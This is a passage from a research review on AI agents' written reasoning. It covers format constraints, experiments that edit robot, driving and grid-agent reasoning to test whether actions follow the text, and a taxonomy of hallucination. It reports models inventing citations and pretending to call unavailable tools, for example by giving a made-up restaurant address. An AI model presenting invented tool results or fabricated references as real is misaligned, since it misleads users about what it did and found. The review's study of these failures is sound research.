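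Using a tool's results is harder in code, because the script has to handle output the model hasn't seen yet. *Beyond Plain MCP* (Rai, 2026) shows how much this can matter. Three open models wrote scripts for 119 tasks with simulated office tools, with or without notes on what each tool returns, such as a list or a set of named fields.

| Tasks completed, % | JSON tool calls | Code, with notes | Code, without notes |
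|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7 | 99.2 | 97.5 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 86.6 | 89.1 | 66.4 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1 | 55.5 | 16.0 |

With a few words of documentation for the tools, code did better than JSON for all three models, though Gemma's gain could be chance. Without the documentation, code did much worse for two of the three. The documentation made more difference to those two models than the choice between code and JSON, so a comparison of the two formats is hard to interpret unless we know what the model was told about its tools.

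### Does a strict format make models reason worse?

An agent's output must follow a fixed format for software to read it, but some researchers suspect that fixed formats make models reason worse. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), a common starting point for this debate, reports that tight format restrictions can hurt performance, especially on reasoning tasks. In one test, Claude 3 Haiku scored 87.0% when the prompt simply asked for JSON and 23.4% when it also specified the exact fields. But Gemini 1.5 Flash only fell from 89.7% to 89.2%, and Claude lost only about 7 points when the same kind of restriction was applied to XML, another labelled format. Because the 64-point drop appears in one model and one format, it looks more like a problem with that combination than a general effect of fixed formats.

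Requiring a fixed format can reduce accuracy in two ways. Asking for the format may distract the model or change how it works through the problem. Software that enforces the format by blocking every token that would break its grammar can also push the model away from what it would otherwise have written.

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. It tested ten models, with extended reasoning switched off, on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles. Asking for a format lowered the accuracy of the six open models by an average of 0.9 to 6.6 points, depending on the model, and enforcing the format usually lowered it slightly further. Three recent closed models gained an average of one to three points when asked for a format. The open models recovered most of their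 lost accuracy when they could reason freely before writing the formatted answer.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes the loss to enforcement instead. In its three models, asking for JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points, while enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points in Qwen3-8B, 4.4 in gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 in Llama-3.1-8B. The disagreement with Lee and colleagues is smaller than it looks, because they also tested Qwen3-8B and found that enforcement added about 2 points to its loss. The paper's opposite conclusion rests mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, an older model that Lee and colleagues didn't test. An early result for Qwen was wrong because the model's reasoning had been cut off, an easy mistake to make in this kind of test.

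Rigid output formats can hurt small models the most. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that a model with fewer than 3 billion parameters may need to write out partial results, and that a rigid format gives it no suitable place to do so. The model might then produce a "wrong answer, valid schema", which passes every format check.

This helps to explain why a strict JSON list worked so well for CP-SAT. The model has to copy durations and dependencies from the text into the list, so it does little reasoning inside the format. The direct condition in the same study required JSON with no explanation, but the answer had to include a total that takes up to 100 dependent steps to calculate. Letting the models calculate in prose and then convert the answer to JSON might have raised the 5% considerably.

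## Whether the actions depend on what was written

CP-SAT computed its schedules only from the list the model wrote, so the list must have contributed to their accuracy. Reasoning text may not contribute to accuracy, because the model that chooses the action can also read the original request and, in a robot, the camera image.

If a delivery agent writes that package 1 is in Lyon and then drives to Lyon, the text may have caused the drive, or the request may have caused both. To find out, researchers have to change the text, keep everything else the same and see what the agent does.

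Deleting the text shows whether the agent needs it, and replacing it with text that points to a different action shows whether it influences the agent. Text can influence an agent that doesn't need it. For example, an agent that would have driven to Lyon without the text might still drive to Paris if someone inserted a sentence placing package 1 there. Accuracy depends on whether the agent needs the text, but influence also matters to anyone who hopes to correct an agent by editing its reasoning.

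### One altered step in a chain of thought

Researchers first studied this in question-answering models. A chain of thought is *faithful* if it reflects how the model reached its answer. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) trace doubts about faithfulness to 2023, when Turpin and colleagues found that a biasing feature in the prompt could sway a model's answer without appearing in its written justification. The same year, Lanham and colleagues tested whether a model needed its written reasoning by removing steps or making it answer early.

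Jia and Mu's own experiment tests whether a written step influences what the model does next. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in several steps, altered one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue from there. In the school mathematics questions, they changed a number or an operation. In the other two question sets, they inserted verbal errors, such as a confident claim that a wrong option was correct.

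| Altered steps followed by a wrong answer, % | School mathematics | Knowledge questions | Hard reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9 | 22.3 | 40.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4 | 62.8 | 65.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1 | 2.7 | 16.8 |

Gemma's text had more influence where the model was weaker, with normal accuracy falling from 86.5% on the mathematics to 57.9% on the hard reasoning tasks. The different kinds of error don't explain this trend, because changing a number led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of the school mathematics cases but 64.5% of the cases in a harder arithmetic task. But the automatic scoring exaggerated the trend. In a random sample checked by two people, the altered step carried through in 0%, 15% and 24% of cases across the three sets.

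DeepSeek could use its reasoning and still have low figures, because its training encourages it to check its work, and a model that corrects a wrong number has used the text. All three models could also redo the calculation in the text they wrote after the altered step. The experiment therefore measures the influence of one step, and a chain of thought could strongly affect the answer even if no single step did. The models were also fairly small, and the experiment tested their answers rather than their actions.

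### A person corrects a robot's reasoning

Zawalski and colleagues ran an early test with actions on their robot model, which writes its reasoning before it moves. They chose three of its hardest tasks: putting a mushroom in a cup, picking up an unfamiliar object and picking up an object that wasn't yellow. On its own, the robot succeeded in 32% of attempts.

A person could then interrupt once per attempt with a remark such as "the cup is tall" or "release the mushroom now!" ChatGPT rewrote the robot's reasoning to fit the remark, and the new text stayed fixed for five steps while the robot continued. The success rate rose to 80%.

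Some of that gain comes from having a person watch the robot and tell it what it got wrong. To account for this, Zawalski and colleagues gave the same single correction to two robot models that write no reasoning, using ChatGPT to work it into their instructions, and neither model improved as much. This suggests that reasoning text is a good place to put a correction, but the model trained on reasoning might also respond better to language in general. Putting the same corrections into that model's instructions, without editing its reasoning, would have tested this.

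Zawalski and colleagues warn that a robot could write a plan and then depart from it, although they found that its reasoning and actions usually matched. *Do What You Say* (2025) calls the mismatch between a written plan and the outcome of the robot's movements the "embodied CoT faithfulness gap". It narrows the gap by choosing, from several candidate actions, one that follows the plan. This check gives the plan some of the control over the robot's actions that a formal description has over a solver.

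*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) argues, though, that agreement between text and action isn't enough. For example, Zawalski and colleagues' robot once labelled a hammer as a screwdriver in its reasoning and then reached for the hammer, which was consistent with its incorrect description of the scene.

### Right reasoning under a wrong instruction

The human-correction experiment changed the reasoning and added a person's knowledge at the same time. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) tested changes to the reasoning alone, using DeepThinkVLA, a 2.9-billion-parameter vision-language-action model that controls a simulated robot arm. The model repeatedly writes a short passage about the scene and the next movement, then issues ten small actions.

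They used a program that replaces the name of each object in a text with the name of another, so that "turn on the stove" becomes "turn on the cream cheese box". They could apply it to the instruction, the reasoning or both, and they ran 600 episodes in each of four conditions. An episode counted as a success if the simulator confirmed that the robot had completed the original task within 300 steps.

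| Instruction | Reasoning text | Success, % |
|---|---|---|
| Right | The model's own | 97.3 |
| Right | The model's own, with objects renamed | 76.5 |
| Objects renamed | The model's own, written from the renamed instruction | 11.5 |
| Objects renamed | What the model writes when given the right instruction | 59.3 |

Comparing the last two rows isolates the effect of the text. In both, the robot had the same wrong instruction and started from the same positions. To produce the text for the last row, the researchers showed the model the current camera image with the right instruction, kept the reasoning it wrote and threw away its actions. They then ran the model again with the wrong instruction and the saved reasoning. The right instruction could affect the robot's movements only through that text.

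The camera image couldn't reveal the task either. All ten tasks took place in the same scene, with the same stove, bowl, plate, cabinet and wine bottle, so every goal was possible. Replacing the reasoning raised success by 47.8 points, with gains on all ten tasks, so the reasoning did more than repeat what the image already determined. Success on "turn on the stove" rose from 3.3% to 90%, but success on "put the wine bottle on the rack" rose only from 0% to 10%.

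Success still fell 38.0 points short of the normal rate, well above the shortfall of 5 to 15 points that Trinh and colleagues had predicted before the experiment. They had expected the reasoning to carry nearly all the information about which object to use. The wrong instruction may still have partly influenced the movements directly, or the model may have handled two conflicting texts badly.

Performance fell by 20.8 points when the instruction was right but the reasoning was wrong. That may understate the influence of the text, because most of the substitute names referred to objects that weren't in the scene. The researchers examined five episodes of the stove task. In three, the reasoning named an absent object, such as a moka pot, and the robot turned on the stove anyway. In the other two, the reasoning named the cream cheese, which was on the table, and the robot went for that instead.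 Five episodes can't establish a pattern, but it would be easy to split all 600 by whether the named object was present.

The size of the drop also depended on how much the robot needed language. In an earlier run across four sets of ten tasks, renaming objects in the reasoning lowered the score by 19.3 points on the set just described and by between 3.2 and 6.2 points on the others. In one of the others, the goal was always to put a bowl on a plate. In another, nearly every task had its own scene, so the image alone was almost enough to identify the task.

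These results come from one model and ten simulated tasks. As Trinh and colleagues acknowledge, the main comparison also doesn't separate the effect of removing wrong reasoning from the effect of adding right reasoning. A run with the wrong instruction and no reasoning would show how much of the 47.8 points comes from each.

### When the instruction is already right

Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, edited the same robot model's reasoning and got a much less encouraging result. They ran the same 100 episodes with eight versions of the reasoning, always giving the model the correct instruction. The tasks came from LIBERO-Plus, which changes the lighting and textures and adds distracting objects.

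| Reasoning text | Success, % | Gripper commands that changed, % |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 86 | 0 |
| Corrected | 89 | 19.1 |
| Wrong about what the gripper holds | 87 | 26.7 |
| Wrong about which object is which | 87 | 25.8 |
| Wrong about positions | 88 | 24.2 |
| Opposite action, such as "release" for "grasp" | 91 | 18.8 |
| Gibberish | 90 | 22.2 |
| None | 91 | 18.6 |

The robot did no better with correct reasoning than with gibberish, and it did at least as well with no reasoning as with its own. With 100 episodes, the test could have missed differences of up to about ten points. The text clearly had some effect, since each edit changed about a fifth to a quarter of the gripper commands, but the edits didn't push the robot in the direction their content would suggest.

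A larger test had the same outcome. Karnik and colleagues trained a second model to predict whether a partly written passage would turn out correct, and used it to steer the robot's reasoning as the robot wrote. The share of correct statements about what the gripper was holding rose from 69.3% to 90.2%, and the share of correct action choices rose from 68.8% to 85.9%. But the success rate over 1,509 episodes went from 78.9% to 78.3%, because the steering turned 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures.

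They also compared what the robot wrote with how its fingers moved. After the unsteered model stated an intention to grasp or release something, the fingers moved as stated in 9.0% of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9% and hardly moved in the rest. The opposite movements are stronger evidence of unfaithfulness than the cases with little movement, which are weak evidence because a robot that writes "pick up the cream cheese" may need its next ten actions just to reach it.

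The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Trinh and colleagues found their largest effect when the robot's instruction was wrong and only the reasoning gave the right goal. Karnik and colleagues never gave the robot a wrong instruction, so it didn't need the reasoning. Reasoning that a robot doesn't need when its instruction is correct can still redirect it when nothing else identifies the correct task.

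Both studies tested the remaining condition, in which the instruction is right but the object names in the passage are wrong. Averaging Trinh and colleagues' figures over the four sets of tasks gives an expected loss of about 8 points. Karnik and colleagues measured a gain of 1 point, with a margin of error from a loss of 5 to a gain of 7. If their 100 episodes covered the four sets about equally, the mix of tasks doesn't quite explain the difference. The kind of edit may explain the rest, since Trinh and colleagues replaced every object name in the passage, while Karnik and colleagues changed one type of claim and left the other text alone. Running both edits on the same episodes would settle whether it does.

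The 91% with no reasoning is the most important figure for accuracy. The text the robot writes while acting seems to add nothing on these tasks, which fits the finding that robots can benefit from training on reasoning and then run without it. *TacitVLA* (2026) applies this by training the model on reasoning text while preventing the part that chooses movements from reading it.

### A driving model that responds to its text

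Karnik and colleagues applied the same steering method to Alpamayo 1.5, a model that drives a simulated car. In one scene, the car was approaching a yellow left-turn arrow, but the model's reasoning was about the green light for traffic going straight. When the researchers substituted reasoning that mentioned the arrow and called for a stop, the planned path changed so that the car slowed down. The planned path's average distance from the recorded drive fell from 8.83 metres to 2.02.

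Steering raised the share of correct reasoning from 75.9% to 90.0%, as judged by another AI model. On the 300 hardest of 888 driving clips, the number with a collision fell from 46 (15.3%) to 32 (10.7%). Karnik and colleagues conclude that the driving model acts on its corrected reasoning.

The collision figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers picked the 300 clips in which the unsteered car had strayed more than 30 metres from the recorded route. A car that did badly partly by chance will tend to do better on a second attempt, even without steering. Across all 888 clips, collisions fell only from 144 to 136, so in the 588 easier clips they must have risen from 98 to 104. A fresh unsteered run on the same 300 clips would show how much of the improvement was due to chance.

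Another control is evidence that luck isn't the whole explanation. When the model wrote four passages and acted on the one rated best, the share of correct reasoning rose to 85.9%, but collisions on the hard clips didn't fall. More accurate text therefore doesn't reliably make the driving safer, either. The scene with the yellow arrow is clearer evidence that the text influences the driving, because only the text changed, but it is a single example.

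### The belief-action gap

Robot models are small and use much of their capacity for images and movement. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies gpt-oss-20b, a general language model trained to reason, in a much simpler world. The agent moves through a 9 × 9 grid of walls and open cells, where it must pick up a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. At every step, it sees the whole grid as text, writes its reasoning and chooses left, right, up or down.

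The researchers wanted to know whether bad moves come from a wrong picture of the situation or from a failure to act on a right one. They used the model's internal activations to estimate the agent's "belief", a set of probabilities for where it is, whether it has the key and whether the door is open. They then used the agent's moves to infer how much it values each situation. Both are statistical estimates, not direct readings of what the model computes.

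The belief-action gap is the value the agent gives up by not choosing the best move according to its own estimated beliefs and values:

*R* = max over *a* of Σ *q*(*s*) *g*(*T*(*s*, *a*)) − Σ *q*(*s*) *g*(*T*(*s*, *a*\*))

Here *q*(*s*) is the estimated probability of situation *s*, *T*(*s*, *a*) is the situation that move *a* leads to, *g* is the estimated value of that situation, and *a*\* is the move the agent made. In the paper's worked example, going up has an expected value of 3.95, but the agent goes right, which has an expected value of 2.47, so the gap is 1.48. If the agent had gone up, the gap would be zero, even if its beliefs were completely wrong.

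Across 200 runs with 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the researchers forced the model to move without reasoning and 0.268 after it had reasoned. The model's estimate of the situation became less precise, however. In situations kept out of training, the activations identified the agent's exact cell 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% afterwards. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes actions more consistent with the available information without making that information more precise.

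The fall in the gap should be interpreted cautiously because one set of values was fitted to the moves made without reasoning and another to the moves made after it. The first set predicted only 29.2% of moves in new situations, barely more than the 25% expected from guessing among four directions, while the second predicted 45.2%. Moves tend to look more consistent with values that fit them more closely, so some of the fall may come from the better fit. The experiments that changed the text are stronger evidence.

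### How an early decision can still depend on the text

In a separate set of 95 runs, Okcu and colleagues interrupted the reasoning at many points and made the model choose a move immediately, to find when its preferred move stopped changing. In the median decision, this happened 49% of the way through the text, and the model changed its preference six times on average before settling. When it clearly stated its choice in the text, it nearly always did so after it had settled, typically about 520 tokens later.

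The same model responded strongly when the researchers changed its text, although the previous result seems to suggest that half the reasoning has no effect on the move. They took the beginning of the reasoning from one decision and placed it after the grid from another, where the model had made a different move. Across 396 such pairs, the model gave an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move from the decision that supplied the reasoning, depending on how much text they transplanted, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the move from the decision that supplied the grid.

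Adding a single sentence was often enough to change the model's move. The researchers added a claim that, on a second look, the model's next-best move was the correct one. When the model had given its eventual choice a probability below 0.7, it always switched to the suggested move. At 0.95 or above, it still switched in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence of similar form changed the preferred move in 9.6% of cases.

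Early commitment is compatible with causal influence because an agent that keeps its preference when its reasoning is left alone may still change it when someone edits the text. Suppose the delivery agent works out in the first half of its reasoning that package 1 is in Lyon, and from then on prefers to drive there. It spends the second half checking the route and finds nothing that favours another action, so its preference stays the same. If someone inserts a sentence that places package 1 in Dijon, the agent has a reason to act differently, and its preference may change.

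The first half of the text may also have helped produce the decision. The point of commitment came later in longer passages, 60% of the way through in the longest quarter of passages compared with 32% in the shortest quarter. If longer passages accompany harder decisions, this fits Jia and Mu's finding that the text matters more on harder tasks.

The researchers could identify the point at which the model committed to a choice only afterwards, so developers could not use it to stop the model early and save tokens. Even when the model gave its eventual choice a probability above 0.9, its preference still had an 8.9% chance of changing at least once.

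In the transplant experiment, the model mostly followed inserted reasoning about a different position, even though the current grid was in the prompt. When actions depend this strongly on the text, correcting it is worthwhile, but an error in it can also override accurate information elsewhere in the prompt.

### Better actions that the model doesn't choose

A model can also have useful information that affects neither its text nor its actions. In three of Okcu and colleagues' cases, the agent moved into a wall even though the model, when prompted separately, correctly identified the way as blocked. *Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often something similar happens in three models, using a small grid with hidden obstacles and WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent has to buy a product that matches a request.

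They trained a simple statistical readout to predict, from a model's internal activations, which available action was better. In the grid, "better" meant a shorter path to the goal given the obstacles seen so far. In the shop, it meant a higher average reward when the model continued from that product 40 times. They then compared the readout's prediction with the action the model preferred.

In the grid, the readout was right and the model wrong in 34.2% to 58.3% of decisions, depending on the model, and the reverse happened in less than 2%. In the shop, the readout was right and the model wrong in 39.8% to 43.9% of comparisons between products, and the reverse happened in 8.3% to 12.7%. Luo and colleagues use the term *value-policy dissociation* for this pattern, in which the activations contain information about which action is better but the model's choice doesn't reflect it.

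The result may be partly due to the readout itself, because it was trained on the right answers. An activation could contain the positions of the goal and every obstacle even if the model had never compared the routes, and the readout could learn to make that comparison during training. To test whether the information could affect behaviour, Luo and colleagues changed the activations during a run to favour the action selected by the readout. Success in the grid rose from 14% to 30% for the weakest model and from 59% to 68% for the strongest. In the shop, the average reward of the larger Qwen model rose from 0.36 to 0.45. The changes influenced the models' choices, but the readout still provided guidance that the models had not produced themselves.

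Luo and colleagues read the activations before the models had written anything. Two of the models had no built-in reasoning, and the third ran at its lowest reasoning setting. Their results therefore don't show whether written reasoning would close the gap. It plausibly could, because a model that writes out the length of each route can refer back to those lengths when it chooses. The fall in Okcu and colleagues' belief-action gap is weak evidence for this. A better test would be to count the decisions the model gets wrong even though the readout is right, then let the model reason in writing and count them again. Repeating the second count with reasoning taken from another decision would show whether any improvement came from the content of the text.

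## Whether written representations reduce hallucination

An agent that closely follows what it writes will also act on any false statements in it. Written representations therefore reduce hallucination only if they make false statements rarer or easier to catch, and how well they do so depends on the kind of false statement.

### Five kinds of hallucination

Researchers use the word for quite different errors. In the delivery example, five of them look like this:

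| Kind | Example | What can rule it out | How it can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an object or tool that doesn't exist | `drive dijon marseille`, when the task has no Marseille | A program that accepts only declared names | The model declares Marseille itself |
| Asserting a false state | "Package 1 is in Dijon" | A comparison with the request, a sensor or a simulator | Nothing outside the file contradicts it |
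| Breaking a precondition | Loading package 1 in Lyon while the truck is in Dijon | A solver or a plan checker | The model leaves the precondition out of the domain file |
| Altering a tool's result | A tracking tool returns 14:05 and the agent reports 14:50 | A program that passes the result straight to the user | The model misstates it in the accompanying text |
| Answering when no answer is available | A plan for package 1 when the only road out of Lyon is closed | A solver that finds no plan | The model describes the road as open |

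A *typed* representation assigns every item a kind, such as city or package, so a program can reject a line like `(package-at lyon p1)`, which has the city and the package in the wrong order. Types and checks work best against nonexistent names and broken preconditions, because a program can find both by comparing one part of the representation with another. But the model may have written both parts. If a formalizer invents a city called Marseille and declares it in the description, the invented name passes every check. Types and checks protect much better when the names come from a map database and the rules from an expert.

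Types hardly help against false states, since a false fact such as `(package-at p1 dijon)` can still be well formed. On impossible tasks, a solver has an advantage because its search can establish that no plan exists, while the models that planned in prose rarely detected the problem. But if the formalizer omits an open road, the solver will wrongly report that the delivery is impossible.

Where an error began also matters. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 312 papers and company reports, suggests recording separately whether a premise lacked support, whether an inference was invalid, and whether later steps reused the error. In one case, a model gives the remainder of 1024 divided by 33 as 29 instead of 1, then uses the wrong value in later products. Correcting only the final answer would leave these errors in the working.

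Two people independently marked 48 reasoning texts in this way, and in 41 of them they agreed on where the first error was or that there was none. Written reasoning can therefore make an error easier to find and fix, even if it doesn't make errors less common.

### Explaining what another agent did

The most direct comparison of representations comes from a task in which a language model explains another agent's actions. A medic and an engineer search a simulated grid of 20 rooms, where the engineer clears rubble and the medic treats victims. GPT-4 receives the current situation and one agent's action, and has to explain why the agent took it.

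Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 produced the fewest hallucinations across 30 explanations when it was given a *decision path*. To produce the path, the researchers trained a decision tree, a branching series of simple tests, to imitate the agent, and a program wrote out the tests that led to the agent's action. For example, if the tests check only whether rooms are unexplored, the agent is probably exploring and ignoring rubble. In the other two conditions, GPT-4 received either five examples of situations and the agent's actions in them, or neither a decision path nor examples.

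The same group ran a larger test in *Understanding Your Agent* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023). These are the hallucination rates for four of its seven types of situation:

| Explanations with a hallucination, % | Decision path | List of states and actions | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent clears rubble at once, motive ambiguous | 5 | 38 | 32 |
| Agent explores first, goal several steps away | 15 | 50 | 60 |
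| Agent explores first, goal one step away | 8 | 38 | 32 |
| Agent follows a fixed route | 5 | 57 | 30 |

Averaged over all seven types, the rate was about 9% with the decision path and 32% with neither representation. In three of the four rows, the rate was higher with the list of states than with neither representation. Zhang and colleagues think this is because GPT-4 made more cautious claims when it had no information about the agent's habits. A list of examples seems to have led it to make specific claims without showing which ones were true.

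GPT-4 also had to predict the agent's next action from its own explanation, and the researchers found no significant correlation between its prediction accuracy and its hallucination rate. When the agent followed a fixed route, GPT-4 predicted 65% of the next actions correctly from the list of states but only 40% from the decision path. The examples showed the agent moving north and south in a regular pattern, but GPT-4 never correctly explained why. An agent's success rate may therefore be a poor measure of how much of its text is invented.

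Each accuracy figure comes from only 20 explanations, so two explanations can move it by ten points. More importantly, other software, not GPT-4, wrote the decision path. GPT-4 received this compact and mostly accurate summary and used it to describe an action it hadn't chosen. The experiment is good evidence that a model invents less when given a well-chosen input, but it doesn't show much about whether a model invents less after writing its own notes, which might contain inventions too.

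A later version, *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), tested whether people notice the false content. The 29 participants predicted the agent's next move more accurately after reading explanations based on the decision path than after reading no explanation. But the statements they marked as false or illogical had no significant relationship to the actual hallucinations. The participants were university students with no special knowledge of the agents, and experts might do better. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that readable text will let ordinary users filter out hallucinations themselves.

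### Copying a tool's result

A model that receives accurate information can still alter it when writing it out. In *Structured Hallucination in Tool-Using Agents*, Hoang measured how often this happens in a working travel assistant. The model received a fixed list of flights from a real search service and had to present it to the user. The test covered 50 queries under four conditions, for 200 trials.

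In three conditions, the model rewrote the flight data as formatted text, a block of JSON, or JSON that the model provider forced to fit a schema. On average, the model reproduced 87% to 89% of the fields correctly, with no meaningful difference between the formats. Typical errors were wrong times, shortened names and missing rows. Some shortened names may have been harmless, but a wrong departure time isn't, and none of these errors triggered a warning. A schema can require a time to be in the right format, but it can't detect that the model wrote `14:50` instead of `14:05`.

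At an error rate of 12% per field, only 0.88⁶, or 46%, of flights with six fields would be completely right if errors were independent. The true share is probably higher because errors tend to cluster, especially in long lists. The formats did differ on the longest lists. Some outputs silently lost rows and others broke off when they reached a streaming limit, while the enforced schema worked but took 1.5 times as long.

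In the fourth condition, the software sent the flight data directly to the user's screen, alongside the model's text. This condition scored 100%, which Hoang describes as true "by construction" because the model never rewrote the data. The score is therefore not evidence that the model had become more accurate. This condition was also 3.8 times faster than formatted text.

This solution works when the user needs the tool's result itself. An agent choosing a flight must still read the list and could misread it. But it could write only the row number of its choice and let a program copy the details into the booking. This would prevent mistyped times, though not a bad choice. Kumar and Rana's theory that hallucination comes from reasoning without a clear model of the problem explains a broken precondition much better than a mistyped time.

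A model can also copy a result faithfully and then draw a conclusion that the result doesn't support. *From Proof to Program* (2025) describes this in competition mathematics, where models with a code interpreter sometimes search for an answer numerically instead of working out why it is correct. For example, a model might run a program that confirms a pattern for the first thousand whole numbers, then claim that the pattern holds for all of them. The paper calls this "tool-induced myopia" and counts it as hallucination even when the code runs correctly and the final answer is right.

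### A format with no place for "I don't know"

A strict format that requires something in every field can encourage a model to invent content. Niimi (2026), in *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash for ten well-known journal articles on each of 25 topics in computer science. The prompt required JSON with a journal, volume, issue and page numbers for every article, and included the instruction "All fields must be filled in". Many of the best-known papers appeared at conferences and have no such details. The models had no search tool, and students checked every answer on Google Scholar.

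With little or no reasoning, the models often listed conference papers or preprints instead of the journal papers requested. These made up 74.8% of GPT-5.2's entries and 66.0% of Gemini's. With reasoning, those rates fell to 13.2% and 26.0%. But 11% to 13% of the entries now described a real paper falsely, for example by attributing a conference paper to a journal, and another 11% to 12% described papers that didn't exist.

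Niimi concludes that reasoning replaces honest violations with errors that are harder to detect. Reasoning led the models to invent more, but also to return more of what users had requested. If we subtract all three kinds of error, the share of entries that were real journal articles rose from at most 25% to about 62% for GPT-5.2, and from at most 34% to about 50% for Gemini. On a separate accuracy score that ignored the journal requirement, GPT-5.2 improved slightly, from 1.48 to 1.56 out of 2, while Gemini fell from 1.57 to 1.37.

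The study also can't separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of the format, because every condition used the same required fields. Niimi chose journal articles partly to stop the models from declining to answer. Repeating the test with optional fields and an entry for "no suitable article found" would show how much of the fabrication came from the required format. Earlier comparisons of strict and free formats measured whether the final answer was right, which wouldn't reveal fabrication caused by the format.

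### One question answered in three ways

A written plan might reduce factual errors by dividing a hard question into easier ones. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 1,433 questions that require several facts, such as which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital. The plan for this question is to list the founding members, then find their capitals, then pick the northernmost. People checked every plan, so a faulty plan couldn't cause a wrong answer.

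Nine models answered questions from memory, without a search tool, under three conditions. In the direct condition, they received only the question. In the planned condition, they also received the whole plan and some worked examples, and answered all the steps at once. In the step-by-step condition, they received each step in a separate call, without the original question or the other steps. A program inserted earlier answers where a step needed them.

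These are simple averages over the six sets of questions:

| Model | Direct accuracy, % | Change with the plan, points | Change step by step, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 16.9 | +9.9 | +7.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 40.2 | +11.5 | +11.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5 | +0.6 | −3.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 72.6 | +0.3 | −3.7 |

The strongest models gained nothing from the written plan, probably because they can work out such a plan themselves. GPT-5.1 ran at medium reasoning effort in every condition, so it could reason before giving its "direct" answer. A plan also can't supply a fact the model doesn't know. In an error analysis, about 67% of failures were knowledge gaps, where the model was wrong both with and without the plan.

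The plans were still useful for finding errors. The planned and direct versions ask for the same thing, so if their answers differ, at least one must be wrong. Madhwal and colleagues therefore had the model reply "I don't know" when the two answers conflicted. The idea is that a model gives the same answer each time for a fact it has learned, while an invented answer tends to change with the wording.

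For Llama-3.3-70B on one question set, the rule caught 90% of the wrong direct answers, compared with 37% when the researchers asked the model whether it was sure. Across three models and six question sets, the rule had a higher F1 score for spotting wrong answers than asking did in 16 of 18 cases. The main exception was GPT-5.1 on CRAG, where the model often gave the same wrong answer both ways. Asking whether it was sure worked better there, and combining the two checks worked best.

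The paper reports that GPT-5.1's correct answers on one set were 42 times as likely to come with agreement as with disagreement, but this doesn't mean that an answer with agreement is 42 times as likely to be right. A model that repeated itself perfectly would have an infinite score on this measure even if most of its answers were wrong. The method also requires at least one extra call and a good plan for each question, and in this study people had checked the plans.

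### Reasoning training and invented tools

An agent can also hallucinate a tool. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested models on requests that needed a specific tool they didn't have, such as a restaurant directory. The model had either no tools or only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The right response was to admit that it couldn't help. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B instead pretended to use the missing directory and reported that the restaurant was at "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA".

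Their most informative experiment compared two versions of this model, trained with the same data and rewards to use tools. One version called tools directly, while the other had to write out its reasoning first.

| Training | Hallucination with no tool, % | Hallucination with an irrelevant tool, % | Reward on ordinary tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8 | 54.7 | 0.22 |
| Tool calls without reasoning | 41.4 | 63.6 | 0.28 |
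| Reasoning, then tool calls | 90.2 | 100.0 | 0.45 |

Training on school mathematics without tools also raised the hallucination rate. The reasoning versions of several larger models also hallucinated more than their standard counterparts, but the differences were mostly smaller. With no tool available, the rate rose from 3.7% to 6.1% for Qwen3-235B, from 1.0% to 4.4% for Kimi-K2, and from 10.8% for DeepSeek-V3 to 17.6% for DeepSeek-R1. The jump to 90.2% is therefore a poor estimate of the effect in frontier models.

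Yin and colleagues conclude that the reasoning step is more closely associated with the increase than reinforcement learning in general. The matched training makes this plausible, but the version that wrote reasoning also earned a much higher reward, which shows that it learned far more from its training. Perhaps it invented more tools because it had learned more thoroughly that tool calls earn rewards. Yin and colleagues saved copies of the reasoning version during training, so they could compare an early copy with a reward of 0.28 to the version trained without reasoning. If the early copy still hallucinated much more often, the case against written reasoning would be stronger.

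The scoring also combines different errors. Another language model judged the responses and counted calls to invented tools, made-up answers, and any use of the irrelevant tool as hallucination. Trying a calculator on a weather question is a mistake, but it doesn't involve an invented tool. Ordinary agent software would refuse to run a tool that isn't on its list, though it wouldn't stop the model from writing a false address in its reply.

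Telling the model not to use unavailable tools lowered the rate only from 90.2% to 87.5%. Further training on examples of honest refusals lowered it to 55.8%, but the reward on ordinary tool tasks fell from 0.45 to 0.34.

Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, blames the way developers reward and rank models. Under the usual scoring, a correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero. A model that is 10% sure should therefore always guess. If a wrong answer instead costs *c* points and the model has a probability *p* of being right, guessing pays only when

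*p* − *c*(1 − *p*) > 0, or *p* > *c*/(1 + *c*)

If a wrong answer loses one point, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure. Ravikumar cites a set of tests in which reasoning training made models 24% worse on average at declining to answer. He proposes that benchmarks score correct answers, wrong answers and refusals separately.

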